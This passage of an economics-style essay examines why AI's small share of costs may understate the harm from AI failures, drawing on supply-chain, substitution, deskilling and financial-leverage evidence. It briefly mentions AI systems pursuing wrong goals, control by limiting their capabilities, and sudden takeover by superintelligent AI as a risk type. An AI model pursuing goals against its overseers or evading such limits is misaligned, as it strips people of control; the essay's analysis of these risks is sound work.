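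In an exposure argument, an analyst cannot ignore AI research just because it is a small part of GDP, or treat its influence on later technology as enough to show that a catastrophe will follow. The analyst has to say what harm the faster progress would lead to and then check how much use that harm requires.

### Harms that need wide use

Some of the most serious warnings about AI do depend on wide use. In one of them, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in capability.

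1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better at this work, organisations replace people with it. Competition pushes even reluctant ones to follow, because those that refuse fall behind.
3. The less these institutions need people, the weaker their reasons to look after them become.
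4. Losses of influence in one area make it harder to resist in the others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers may lobby against rules that protect employment.
5. In the end people may be unable to regain their influence, and in the worst case unable to secure what they need to live.

The second step leads to the rest only if AI replaces people across most of the economy and much of government. Widespread assistance is not enough. If every office worker used a chatbot but employers still needed just as many staff, firms would depend on people as much as ever. A fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from them, would be a better warning sign than a rise in the percentage of firms that use AI. Neither would prove the argument, since both shares can fall for many other reasons.

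The third step is the most open to doubt. Retired people do little paid work, yet in many democracies their votes and savings give them considerable political influence, which suggests that people can keep power after employers stop needing them. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners rely on courts, police forces and government offices staffed by people, and that these institutions might behave differently if AI did most of their work. Political scientists have long argued that governments living on oil revenue listen less to their citizens because they need less tax from them. This comparison makes the third step plausible, but countries such as Norway show that oil money need not have this effect where institutions were already strong.

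A low exposure share today is therefore good evidence that this process has not gone far, but poor evidence of how far it will go. The harm is also unlikely to rise in proportion to use. People might lose almost none of their political influence if AI replaced 10 percent of workers, but most of it if AI replaced 90 percent. Extrapolating from the first 10 percent would then badly underestimate the total harm.

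Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes accumulative risk, which has more varied causes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of human prospects. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with one that builds up gradually. In the gradual case, AI causes many smaller kinds of damage, including manipulation, loss of trust and economic disruption. A society could bear any one of these alone, but together they interact and weaken its ability to recover, until an event that it would once have survived brings it down.

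How widely AI must be used to cause this harm depends on which applications are combined. Widespread surveillance requires many cameras and many automated judgements, but a few groups can run a large manipulation campaign. No single application has to be common, so an analyst who checks each one separately could dismiss them all as too small to matter and miss the harm they cause together.

Damage accumulates only if it happens faster than people repair it. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to public institutions each year, and reforms repair 8. After ten years, 20 units remain. If reforms could repair 12, nothing would build up. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore holds only if harm outpaces repair for a long time and the remaining damage makes a later collapse more likely. The first condition is measurable in principle, for example by tracking how long courts take to clear fraud cases. The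 second is much harder to test, because societies seldom collapse and usually have many other problems when they do.

### How far slow diffusion protects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of new methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products. People and firms then decide whether to adopt the products. Adoption rises through diffusion, a wider social process that may require new laws, new habits and differently organised firms. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of invention, a code editor built on them as innovation, and people using such tools to make simple apps as early adoption.

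Each stage takes time, and according to the essay, diffusion is especially slow where safety is at stake. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial. They expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly, so impressive new models do not refute their view.

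Their evidence includes a survey of American doctors. A majority used AI, but often for work such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The distinction between having a tool and depending on it has held up well since then. Adoption by firms has risen quickly, but executives surveyed early in 2026 still used AI for only a small part of their week.

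Slow diffusion protects against harms that grow with use. A hospital that tries a diagnostic system in one ward can discover its faults before the other wards rely on it. This protection is weaker once a product is in place. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that new capabilities now reach users instantly. New faults reach them just as quickly. A bank may spend two years deciding to use an AI model and then receive a faulty update overnight.

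Slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they base their argument about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders, not on the speed of diffusion, which underlies their argument about jobs. The evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. The NCSC's finding that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks supports their view that society can make itself resilient. But in September David Chismon, a senior official at the agency, had warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

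In this case slow diffusion can make matters worse, because the delays that keep a hospital from depending on unreliable AI also keep it from installing better defences. An attacker can start using AI without waiting for a purchasing department's approval, but a hospital may need years to replace an old computer system. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

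They also think people can control AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, even without correcting those goals, for example by limiting what the systems can do. If that is wrong, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not contain one dangerous system inside an AI company.

AI research is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote a scenario of very rapid progress called *AI 2027*, disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that the speed of its progress is limited. Scott Alexander, who wrote a response on that side, treats self-improving AI as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. They also thought in 2025 that the field was nowhere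 near self-improving AI, but conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it.

Their reply is more convincing about deployment than about research. A better model does not shorten a clinical trial or make a court accept automated rulings. But an AI company can use its new model for research the day it is finished, without having to convince an outside customer. The remaining obstacles inside the company are mostly limited computing power and the time experiments take, and the evidence is divided on how much these limit research.

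Slow diffusion leaves more time to respond to gradual disempowerment than to the other harms. But it does not stop the process, which Kulveit and co-authors describe as many small steps that each make sense to whoever takes them. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. Under their approach, governments would respond to problems as they appear. That could work for job losses, which show up in monthly statistics. It would be harder for a loss of political influence, which has no agreed measure and which voters may notice only when they try to reverse a decision and can't.

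## Checking whether the failed part can be replaced

Some of the chips in a car sell for a few cents each, but a factory can't finish the car without them. When such chips ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic, manufacturers had to hold back goods worth far more. The chips are cheap because they are normally plentiful, and a carmaker that already has enough gains only a few cents from having one more. If it runs out, it is left with a car it can't sell.

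An input's share of costs reflects what a little more or less of it is worth. To estimate the harm from losing most of it, an analyst also has to know how easily something else can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers reduce their use of one input relative to another when its relative price rises by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 1, buyers cut back just enough to keep each input's share of spending constant. Above 1, they switch more readily, and the inputs are called substitutes. Below 1, the inputs are called complements, and at 0 firms use them in fixed proportions, such as one steering wheel per car body.

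### Why large losses cost more than the share suggests

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended Hulten's theorem from small changes to larger ones. They point out that Walmart and the whole American electricity industry each had sales of roughly 4 percent of GDP, so the theorem implies that trouble at either would do the same harm, which hardly anyone would expect. In an essay for the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021), Baqaee explains why the harm would differ. If Walmart got into trouble, shoppers would go elsewhere and its share of spending would fall, whereas if electricity ran short, users would bid up the price and its share would soar.

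The theorem still holds for each small step of a large loss, provided the analyst uses the share that applies at that step. When the share rises as the shortage deepens, each step costs more than the one before. In the simplest case, where workers cannot move between producers, Baqaee and Farhi's approximation is

log Y ≈ s × log A + ½ × s(1 − s)(1 − 1/σ) × (log A)²

Here Y is output relative to its starting level, s is the producer's share of sales, A is the fraction of its productivity that remains, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The part before the plus sign is Hulten's theorem, and the rest is the second-order term. Because the second-order term contains the square of log A, it has the same sign whether productivity rises or falls. It is negative for complements, so it makes losses larger and gains smaller. It does the opposite for substitutes and is zero when σ is 1.

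The oil shocks of the 1970s show the size of the effect. OPEC's production limits, and then the Iranian revolution, raised the price of oil from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980. Crude oil sales rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell about 13 percent below its trend. With the 1972 share, the simple rule gives a loss of 0.018 × 0.13, or 0.23 percent of world output. With the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7 percent, the loss is 0.61 percent. The simple rule therefore understated the damage by a factor of 2.6.

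The 13 percent is open to dispute, but the factor of 2.6 doesn't depend on it. That factor does assume that lost supply caused the whole rise in oil's share. The method also works only after the shock, since nobody in 1972 knew what oil's share would be in 1979. Accounting for complementarity multiplies the estimated loss by 2.6, but the result, 0.61 percent, is still modest.

Baqaee and Farhi note that whole industries tend to be complements but firms within an industry tend to be substitutes, so the second-order term softens the effect of a single firm's failure. A company that loses access to one AI model can often sign up for a rival's the same day, but it would have no replacement if every model failed together. An analyst therefore needs to specify how much of AI has failed before choosing an elasticity for it.

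### A worked example

Suppose AI accounts for 4.6 percent of the economy's costs, which is Acemoglu's share of work that AI takes over or helps with, and a fault destroys 80 percent of what it does. The direct loss is 0.046 × 0.80, or 3.7 percent of output. If the elasticity between AI and everything else is constant, and nobody moves to other work to make up the shortage, output becomes

Y = [0.954 + 0.046 × 0.2^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

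At an elasticity of 0.5, the value Acemoglu uses for substitution between tasks, both exponents equal −1. Output is then 1 ÷ (0.954 + 0.046/0.2) = 1 ÷ 1.184, or about 0.845, so the economy loses 15.5 percent of its output.

The table gives the result for other elasticities. Its last column uses another of Baqaee and Farhi's cases, in which workers can move freely into the failed work but each produces only a fifth as much there as before.

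| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost, nothing reallocated | Amplification factor | Output lost, workers move freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 1.9 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 4.2 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 10 | 12.3% |
| 0 | 80% | 22 | 15.5% |

Even at an elasticity of 1, where the second-order term vanishes, the loss is nearly twice the direct one, because Hulten's theorem works in proportional steps. Reducing an input to a fifth of its original level takes about 160 successive cuts of 1 percent, not 80, and each lowers output by 0.046 percent.

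The last column shows how much the loss depends on whether people can take over AI's work. When other work can't substitute for AI's work, free movement of workers reduces the loss from 80 to 15.5 percent. But almost a fifth of the workforce would then be doing work that fewer than one worker in twenty did before, and all of them would need the skills to do it.

The choice of elasticity matters just as much, and the evidence does not settle it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They argue that it should be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, which averages 0.3 in a survey of many studies and lies between 0.4 and 0.7 in two recent papers. They also note that the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent despite an enormous increase in computing power,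 as one would expect if computers complement other inputs. All this evidence comes from gradual change, mostly improvement, so it is an uncertain guide to a sudden failure. Moving from 0.5 to 0.3 more than doubles the loss in the table, so reporting the loss for only one of these values hides most of the uncertainty in the estimate.

The exposure argument also understates the loss more as the fault gets larger. At an elasticity of 0.5, a fault that destroys 5 percent of AI's work reduces output by 0.24 percent, compared with a direct loss of 0.23 percent, so the argument is almost exactly right. If the fault destroys 50 percent of AI's work, the fall in output is 1.9 times the direct loss, and at 95 percent it is nearly 11 times.

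For any elasticity of 1 or less, the formula implies that losing all AI would reduce output to zero. That cannot be true, because most firms operated without AI five years ago. The formula assumes that nothing else can do AI's work, but most firms today could still do that work another way.

### How long replacement takes

Whether an input is replaceable depends on how much time people have to adjust. Elliott and Jackson distinguish four time horizons. In the short run, firms cannot change their suppliers, prices, workers or methods, and each supplier spreads a shortage evenly over its customers. In the medium run, prices move, and scarce goods go to whoever values them most. In the long run, workers change jobs as well, and in the very long run, firms adopt different methods.

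In their simplest illustration, an economy spends a fifth of its GDP on an input that becomes 10 percent less productive. In the long run, output falls by about 2 percent, as workers shift to making more of the input. In the short run, it falls by 10 percent, because the shortage passes down the supply chain to the final product, leaving workers further along with nothing to work on. In general, the long-run loss depends on the cost of the failed input, while the short-run loss depends on the value of everything made with it. This is why the short-run loss in their chip example is ten times the long-run loss.

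The short-run figure is an upper bound:

short-run loss ≤ size of the shortage × value of the final goods that depend on the input

The loss reaches the bound when the shortage hits every producer of the input and all the firms that make a product need the same inputs. Losses are usually smaller if some buyers have a second supplier that still works, or if a competitor makes the same product in another way. Loops in the supply chain can undo this protection. A toolmaker short of steel delivers fewer tools to the steel mill, which then makes less steel. Repeated rounds of this can push the loss back up to the bound.

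Elliott and Jackson insist that an analyst cannot get the same result just by putting a low elasticity into a standard model. Suppose a pandemic closes the producers of some input for three months. In a standard model, they would be a quarter less productive over the year, and extra workers would move in to compensate. In reality the factories are closed, and up to a quarter of the year's output of everything downstream is lost. Como, Fagnani and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Rigidity and default in production networks*. In their model, firms must fix their plans before they know what will go wrong, so a sector's share of GDP no longer gives the effect of a shock to it, even if no firm has any debt.

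For an input that every supply chain uses, the bound is the size of the shortage. If AI were such an input, losing 80 percent of it could reduce output by up to 80 percent, as in the bottom row of the table. But many firms could carry on without AI for a while, so the bound should cover only the goods that nobody could make without it during the period in question.

### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

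The best-measured case of a local failure spreading through supply chains is Japan's earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6 percent of the country's output, the same share as AI in the example above. Growth in those prefectures fell by 2.2 percentage points, which by itself would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 percentage points.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used data on the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms to compare firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the network. Sales growth over the following year was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a stricken supplier and 3.1 points lower at firms with a stricken customer. It was 2.8 points lower at firms that had no direct dealings with the area but bought from a firm with a stricken supplier. Using these results in a model of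 the whole economy, they estimated that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 points.

The amplification factor of 4.7 implied by this total probably overstates the effect of the links to the rest of Japan. When Carvalho and colleagues removed those links from their model, growth still fell by 0.21 points. Comparing the model's results with and without the links gives a factor of 2.2. The links also may not explain all of the damage, because other economists have attributed the long slump in Japanese industry to the loss of energy output after the disaster, which included the failure of the Fukushima nuclear plant.

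The study also found that inputs from different suppliers were weak substitutes for one another over the year, whereas research on American natural disasters had found that they were complements over a single quarter. Elliott and Jackson see this difference as support for their account, since firms that cannot replace a supplier within weeks may be able to do so within months.

It is hard to tell in advance which failures will spread. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, used public statistics to build plausible supplier networks for six countries, including 6.5 million American firms, and simulated the failure of individual firms. Most failures did little harm to the economy, but a few did a great deal. None of a firm's size, number of connections or sector reliably predicted the damage. Networks that contained only the major connections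 exaggerated the worst losses by a factor of ten or more. Because the links are simulated, the results cannot identify the critical firms in a real economy, but they are a reason to distrust a large amplification factor calculated from a short list of main suppliers.

### AI that stops and AI that gives wrong answers

Staff notice at once when an AI service stops. They can postpone the work, try another model or do it themselves, and the loss depends on how long the work can wait. An insurer can process claims a few days late, but emergency patients need treatment right away.

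Wrong answers are harder to deal with than outages, because nobody looks for a replacement until somebody notices the fault. Suppose a retailer's AI handles 1,000 orders a day. A one-day outage delays 1,000 orders. If the AI instead gets 5 percent of orders wrong and staff take 20 days to notice, the fault also affects 1,000 orders, but by then customers have received the wrong goods and the retailer has to pay to correct the mistakes. Employees who could have processed every order by hand cannot help during those 20 days unless they are also checking the AI's work.

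The constant-elasticity formula suits an outage better than a run of errors, because it cannot represent work that does more damage than not doing it would.

A better model for errors is the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that the name comes from the rubber seals that leaked and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, a product has value only if every step in making it succeeds. Suppose a product takes ten equally costly steps, each of which succeeds 99 percent of the time. Then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of the products are sound. If AI does one of the steps and its success rate drops to 80 percent, only 73 percent are sound, so output falls by 19 percent. If each step counted separately, the extra errors would spoil just 1.9 percent of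 the work. The amplification factor is 10, because each error also wastes the nine other steps.

Checking greatly reduces this loss. If inspectors catch and correct nine out of ten of the extra errors before the next step, output falls by about 1.9 percent, not counting the cost of inspection and repair. When the failure is a wrong answer, "replacement" therefore largely means having someone who can recognise a bad result, which usually takes much the same knowledge as producing a good one.

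### Whether people can still do the work

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, though one may be far more productive than the other, while different tasks are complements. If a firm's billing system fails, clerks may be able to prepare the bills by hand, and then the firm loses little. If they can't, the firm may soon be unable to pay its suppliers, even if everything else is working well. So an analyst should estimate how much of the failed work people could take over before applying any elasticity to what remains.

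Whether staff can replace the failed work can change the result more than the exposure share does. In the same economy, AI accounts for 4.6 percent of costs, a fault destroys 80 percent of its work, and the elasticity is 0.5. If staff can make up three quarters of the missing work, the shortage shrinks to 20 percent and output falls by 1.1 percent. If they can make up only a quarter, the shortage is 60 percent and output falls by 6.5 percent. Both losses are somewhat too low because the calculation ignores the work staff would otherwise have done. Even so, the 3.7 percent loss given by the exposure argument is well above the first figure and well below the second.

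Jones and Tonetti assume that once machines have taken over a task, it never goes back to people. That is reasonable for a study of economic growth over decades. In an emergency, though, firms need to give tasks back to people. They may no longer have enough staff, the remaining staff may not be able to reach the records without the AI, or nobody may remember how to do the work.

There is some evidence that people lose skills they leave to AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish medical centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. The drop is striking because these doctors were experienced specialists. But the study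 compared two periods and was not a randomised experiment, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

Aviation has a longer history of automation. In 2014 Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same holds elsewhere, people may struggle to take over when AI fails, because AI mostly does mental work. The study was small, however, and an office worker rarely has to take over as quickly as a pilot.

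People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skills. Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey, some of whom could use a chatbot while practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam that nobody could use a chatbot for. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. This suggests that how people use AI matters as well as how much they use it, which is encouraging for employers.

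Estimating the harm requires knowing how much of its normal output an organisation could keep up without AI, and none of these studies measured that. A firm can measure it directly by switching the AI off for a day, without telling staff the date in advance, and counting what they get done. A one-day trial will overstate how well the firm would cope with a month-long outage, in which postponed work would pile up and people would get tired.

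Most firms probably still have a good fallback. Few of the executives surveyed early in 2026 had seen AI change employment at their firm, so most of the people who did the work before are presumably still there. Firms that have already reorganised around AI are more worrying. A firm can also become more dependent on AI without using more of it if it stops training people for the work, because its fallback gets worse while its exposure share stays the same.

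### Small gains and large losses

Economists who expect modest gains from AI often rely on complementarity. Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". In the May 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) estimates that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of GDP and people would soon run short of everything else. According to Conversable Economist, Jones calculates in a published essay that GDP would rise by only 19 percent even if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

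Losing AI could do more than modest harm, even if an unlimited supply of it would bring only a modest gain. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI would raise output by 4.8 percent, but losing 80 percent of it would reduce output by 15.5 percent. The difference grows with the share and with the strength of the complementarity. At an elasticity of 0.2, the constant-elasticity formula gives Jones's 19 percent gain in output if half of all inputs became unlimited, but a 76 percent fall if 80 percent of those same inputs were lost. Anyone who argues that other scarce inputs will limit AI's benefits is therefore also assuming the complementarity that makes its failure so harmful.

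Jones similarly argues, in the abstract of his essay, that weak links slow AI's benefits but "may actually speed up the risks", since damage to one link can do great harm. His example is an attacker who uses AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack doesn't require the victims to depend on AI. It makes complementarity more dangerous because an attacker can look for the link whose failure would do the most harm, whereas an accidental fault will usually hit something unimportant.

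For accidental failures, the asymmetry appears only once firms depend on AI. If every firm could return to its old methods overnight, losing AI completely would cost no more than AI had added. On Acemoglu's estimate of the gain, that is about a seventh of what the exposure argument allows for a total loss, so the argument would greatly overstate the harm. The larger losses in the table become possible as firms dismiss the people who know the old methods or stop training new ones, shut down the old systems, and promise customers a speed that only AI can deliver. Going back then takes months of hiring and training, and in the meantime the firm is like a carmaker without chips.

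## Checking who bears the losses and how much they have borrowed

A loss does more damage when it falls on someone who has borrowed heavily. If a saver's shares lose a tenth of their value, the saver is poorer but can keep the shares and wait. If an investment firm bought the same shares with a tenth of the money its own and the rest borrowed, the same fall wipes out the owners' money, and its lenders may lose money next. The exposure share is the same in both cases, so an analyst has to find out separately who would bear the loss and how much they have borrowed.

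### How borrowing multiplies a loss

Economists measure a firm's borrowing by its leverage, which is its assets divided by its capital. Capital is the owners' stake, the part of the funding that the firm never has to repay. Suppose a lender has assets of 100, debts of 95 and capital of 5, so its leverage is 20. Some of its loans go bad and it loses 1. It still owes 95, so the whole loss comes out of capital, which falls to 4, and leverage rises to almost 25. To bring leverage back to 20, the lender has to cut its assets to 80, so it sells assets worth 19 and repays debt with the money.

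| | Assets | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| After a loss of 1 | 99 | 95 | 4 | 24.75 |
| After selling 19 and repaying debt | 80 | 76 | 4 | 20 |

Including the original loss, the balance sheet has shrunk by 20. A firm that keeps its leverage constant and raises no new capital shrinks by its leverage times its loss. A firm with no debt has a leverage of 1, so it shrinks only by what it lost.

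The lender could avoid the sale if investors put in 1 of new capital. It could also live with higher leverage for a while, though regulators limit banks' leverage and creditors become nervous. *Leveraged Losses* (Greenlaw, Hatzius and colleagues, 2008) shows, with data on American investment banks and commercial banks, that large financial firms often cut their leverage in bad times. Their risk models then show larger possible losses, so the firms want more capital behind each dollar of assets. Households rarely respond like this. When a mortgaged house loses value, the owner's leverage rises, and the owner usually does nothing to reduce it.

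The lender can shrink without adding to the economy's loss. If it sells its 19 of bonds to a pension fund at a fair price, the economy has still lost only 1. The damage grows if the sale pushes prices down, or if the lender shrinks by refusing loans to customers who can't borrow elsewhere.

Suppose the sale lowers the price of such assets by 1 percent. The lender's remaining 80 is now worth 79.2, its capital falls from 4 to 3.2, and it has to sell another 15.2. Other firms that own the same assets also lose 1 percent on them, including firms that never made a bad loan. In *The Crisis* (2009), Blanchard, then at the International Monetary Fund, explains why prices can fall a long way. When many firms sell at once, few investors have the money to buy, and those who do will pay little for assets they find hard to value.

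Creditors can also force a sale by withdrawing their money, which economists call a run. Most countries now insure ordinary deposits, so modern runs mostly happen where financial firms borrow from one another for days or weeks at a time. Suppose the lender in the table has lost nothing yet, but its creditors refuse to renew 30 of the 95 it has borrowed. If it can sell quickly only at a 15 percent discount, it must sell assets worth 35.3 to raise 30. It loses 5.3, which is more than its capital, so it becomes insolvent even though all the loans it made were sound. Blanchard notes that a run can start without any initial loss, but that doubts about a firm's assets make one more likely.

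All this applies to losses on AI investments and to losses that AI causes in a firm's operations. The lender in the earlier example lost €20 million because its AI approved 1,000 bad loans. If it had €400 million of capital before the loss, it would have to shrink by 5 percent to restore its ratio. If it had €25 million, it would have to shrink by 80 percent, and even healthy customers would soon find it harder to borrow.

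### From mortgage losses to the 2008 crisis

Ben Stein's August 2007 estimate of subprime losses was small partly because subprime lending was small. Money and Banking's *It's the leverage, stupid!* puts outstanding subprime debt in 2007 at less than $2 trillion, or about 3 percent of all financial liabilities. If all these loans had become worthless, the loss of wealth would have equalled that from a stock market fall of less than 8 percent.

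Blanchard compared three figures in a lecture in November 2008:

- $250 billion of expected losses on American subprime loans and securities, as estimated in October 2007
- $4,700 billion of lost world output, which he projected for 2008 to 2015 (the label on his chart has 2008 to 2010)
- $26,400 billion of lost stock market value around the world since September 2007

The projected loss of output was about 19 times the initial loss, and the fall in share prices was more than 100 times the initial loss. These two losses should not be added together, since share prices fell partly because investors expected the lost output to reduce profits. The factor of 19 is not strictly an amplification factor, because it divides lost output by lost loan value and attributes the whole world recession to subprime loans, although house prices were falling anyway. Still, the initial loss was a poor guide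 to what followed.

Blanchard's explanation starts with lenders who, before house prices fell, had underestimated the risks, held securities that were hard to value, were closely connected across countries, and had very little capital. At the end of 2006, a group of specialist insurers had $34 billion of capital behind more than $3 trillion of guarantees, so claims of little more than 1 percent would have wiped out their capital. Citigroup had $2.1 trillion of assets in vehicles off its balance sheet and $1.8 trillion on it. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which securities were bad, so doubts spread to everyone who held them. Before the crisis, Blanchard and many others had thought that spreading mortgages among so many investors would make such a fall easier to absorb.

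### A forecast from February 2008

Seven months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Greenlaw and colleagues tried to calculate the damage. They began with the mortgage losses. In earlier regional housing busts in California, Texas and Massachusetts, foreclosures had roughly tripled. If the same happened nationally, about $1.5 trillion of mortgages would enter foreclosure over several years. The lender would end up taking the house in a little over half of those cases, and would lose about half of the loan each time. Total losses would be around $400 billion, twelve times Stein's figure.

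They then asked who owned the mortgages. American banks, brokers, hedge funds and other leveraged institutions held about half, so their share of the losses was $200 billion. To find how far these institutions would shrink, the paper uses this formula:

A\* / A = μ × [1 − (1 − k) × L / E]

A is the institutions' total assets before the losses and A\* their assets afterwards. L is their loss, E is their capital at the start, and k is the fraction of the loss that new capital replaces. The last term, μ, is the new leverage divided by the old. Greenlaw and colleagues started from assets of $20.5 trillion and leverage of 10, which gives capital of $2.05 trillion. They assumed that new investors would replace half of the loss and that leverage would fall by 5 percent:

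0.95 × [1 − 0.5 × 200 / 2,050] ≈ 0.904

The institutions would therefore shrink by 9.6 percent, or $1.98 trillion. If leverage stayed the same, they would shrink by only $1 trillion, so nearly half of the result comes from the 5 percent cut in leverage, a number the paper calls "admittedly arbitrary". With a 10 percent cut in leverage and no new capital, they would shrink by $3.85 trillion.

Much of the $1.98 trillion consists of claims that financial firms have on one another. A bank can stop lending to another bank without any household or business losing a loan. After removing these claims, Greenlaw and colleagues estimated that lending to households, businesses and other borrowers outside the leveraged sector would fall by about $910 billion, reducing the growth of such credit by 3 percentage points. They then used past movements in American credit to estimate that economic growth over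 the next year would be 1.3 percentage points lower, within a range of roughly 1 to 1.5. They looked at changes in credit that coincided with banking stress to separate the effect of credit on growth from the effect of growth on credit.

The $1.98 trillion is a reduction in balance sheets, not a loss, so the increase from $200 billion does not mean that losses were amplified tenfold. The forecast fall in output, 1.3 percent of a $14 trillion economy, is about $180 billion, which is less than the mortgage losses themselves. Quoting $2 trillion as the cost of the crisis therefore exaggerates the forecast by a factor of about eleven.

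The forecast, which the authors stressed was rough, correctly predicted that damage to lenders would spread to the rest of the economy, but the recession was much worse than predicted. The formula accounts for lenders that shrink to protect their capital but not for runs, and a run by short-term creditors forced Lehman into default.

### How much of the damage came through the banks

Households were leveraged owners too, as well as banks. A family that buys a house with a 10 percent deposit has leverage of 10, and a 10 percent fall in the price wipes out its stake. The family may then be unable to borrow against the house and may cut its spending to pay down debt.

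Gertler and Gilchrist (2018), in *What Happened*, tried to separate the household and bank channels. For households, they compared American states, which varied widely in how far house prices fell and how large mortgages were relative to income. For banks, they used the interest that financial companies paid on their bonds beyond what the risk of default would justify. This premium jumps when investors lose confidence in the financial system. Gertler and Gilchrist then estimated how employment responded over the following quarters to unexpected movements in each.

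Between early 2007 and early 2010, employment fell 9 percentage points below its trend. Gertler and Gilchrist attribute 5.7 points to disrupted finance, 4.1 to weaker household finances and 1.7 to other effects of lower house prices. These estimates add up to 11.5 points, so they are not shares of the 9-point fall. Either other influences supported employment, or some of the estimates are too high. When Gertler and Gilchrist changed their assumption about whether house prices or financial stress moved first, the estimates became 6.4 for disrupted finance and 3.7 for household finances, so disrupted finance still had the larger effect. The jump in financial stress around Lehman's failure alone accounts for 3.5 points.

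Their results by state also give unusually direct evidence on leverage. A surprise fall of 1 percent in house prices lowered employment by about 0.3 percent after two years through channels other than debt. During the crisis, household debt added another 0.72 percent to that loss in a typical state. This extra effect was about four times as large in states with large mortgages relative to income as in states with small ones.

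### The dot-com crash

If leverage matters this much, large losses among owners with little debt should do much less harm. The usual example is the collapse of internet and technology shares after March 2000, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 45 percent in 30 months. The recession that followed was short and shallow. The index fell by a similar 52 percent after its 2007 peak, but the recession that time was the worst since the 1930s. Money and Banking attributes the difference to leverage, since most owners of American shares had not borrowed to buy them.

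According to figures from Greenlaw and colleagues, Americans held $22.7 trillion of shares in the autumn of 2007, of which banks, brokers and other leveraged investors held less than 1.3 percent. A 10 percent fall in share prices would have cost all owners about $2.3 trillion, but these investors less than $30 billion. Expected mortgage losses were $400 billion, less than a fifth as much, but leveraged institutions would bear $200 billion of them, about seven times what they would have lost from the fall in share prices.

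Two crashes are too few to prove the rule, and they differed in other ways. The Federal Reserve had plenty of room to cut interest rates in 2001, whereas its rate reached zero in December 2008, in the middle of the crisis. House prices were also still rising in 2001, which supported spending. The longer record does fit the rule, since over half a century the S&P 500 fell below its level of a year earlier 14 times, while the United States had 8 recessions.

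Japan is an exception that supports the explanation. When its share prices collapsed in 1990, some of the largest shareholders were banks, which had also made large loans secured on property. The losses left several leading banks barely able to function. An analyst therefore needs to look up who owns the shares before treating a fall in the stock market as safe.

The technology boom also involved debt. Telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and when demand fell short, several went bankrupt, including WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was the largest in American history up to that time. Building AI data centres in 2026 is more like laying that cable than starting an internet shop.

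### AI investment in 2026

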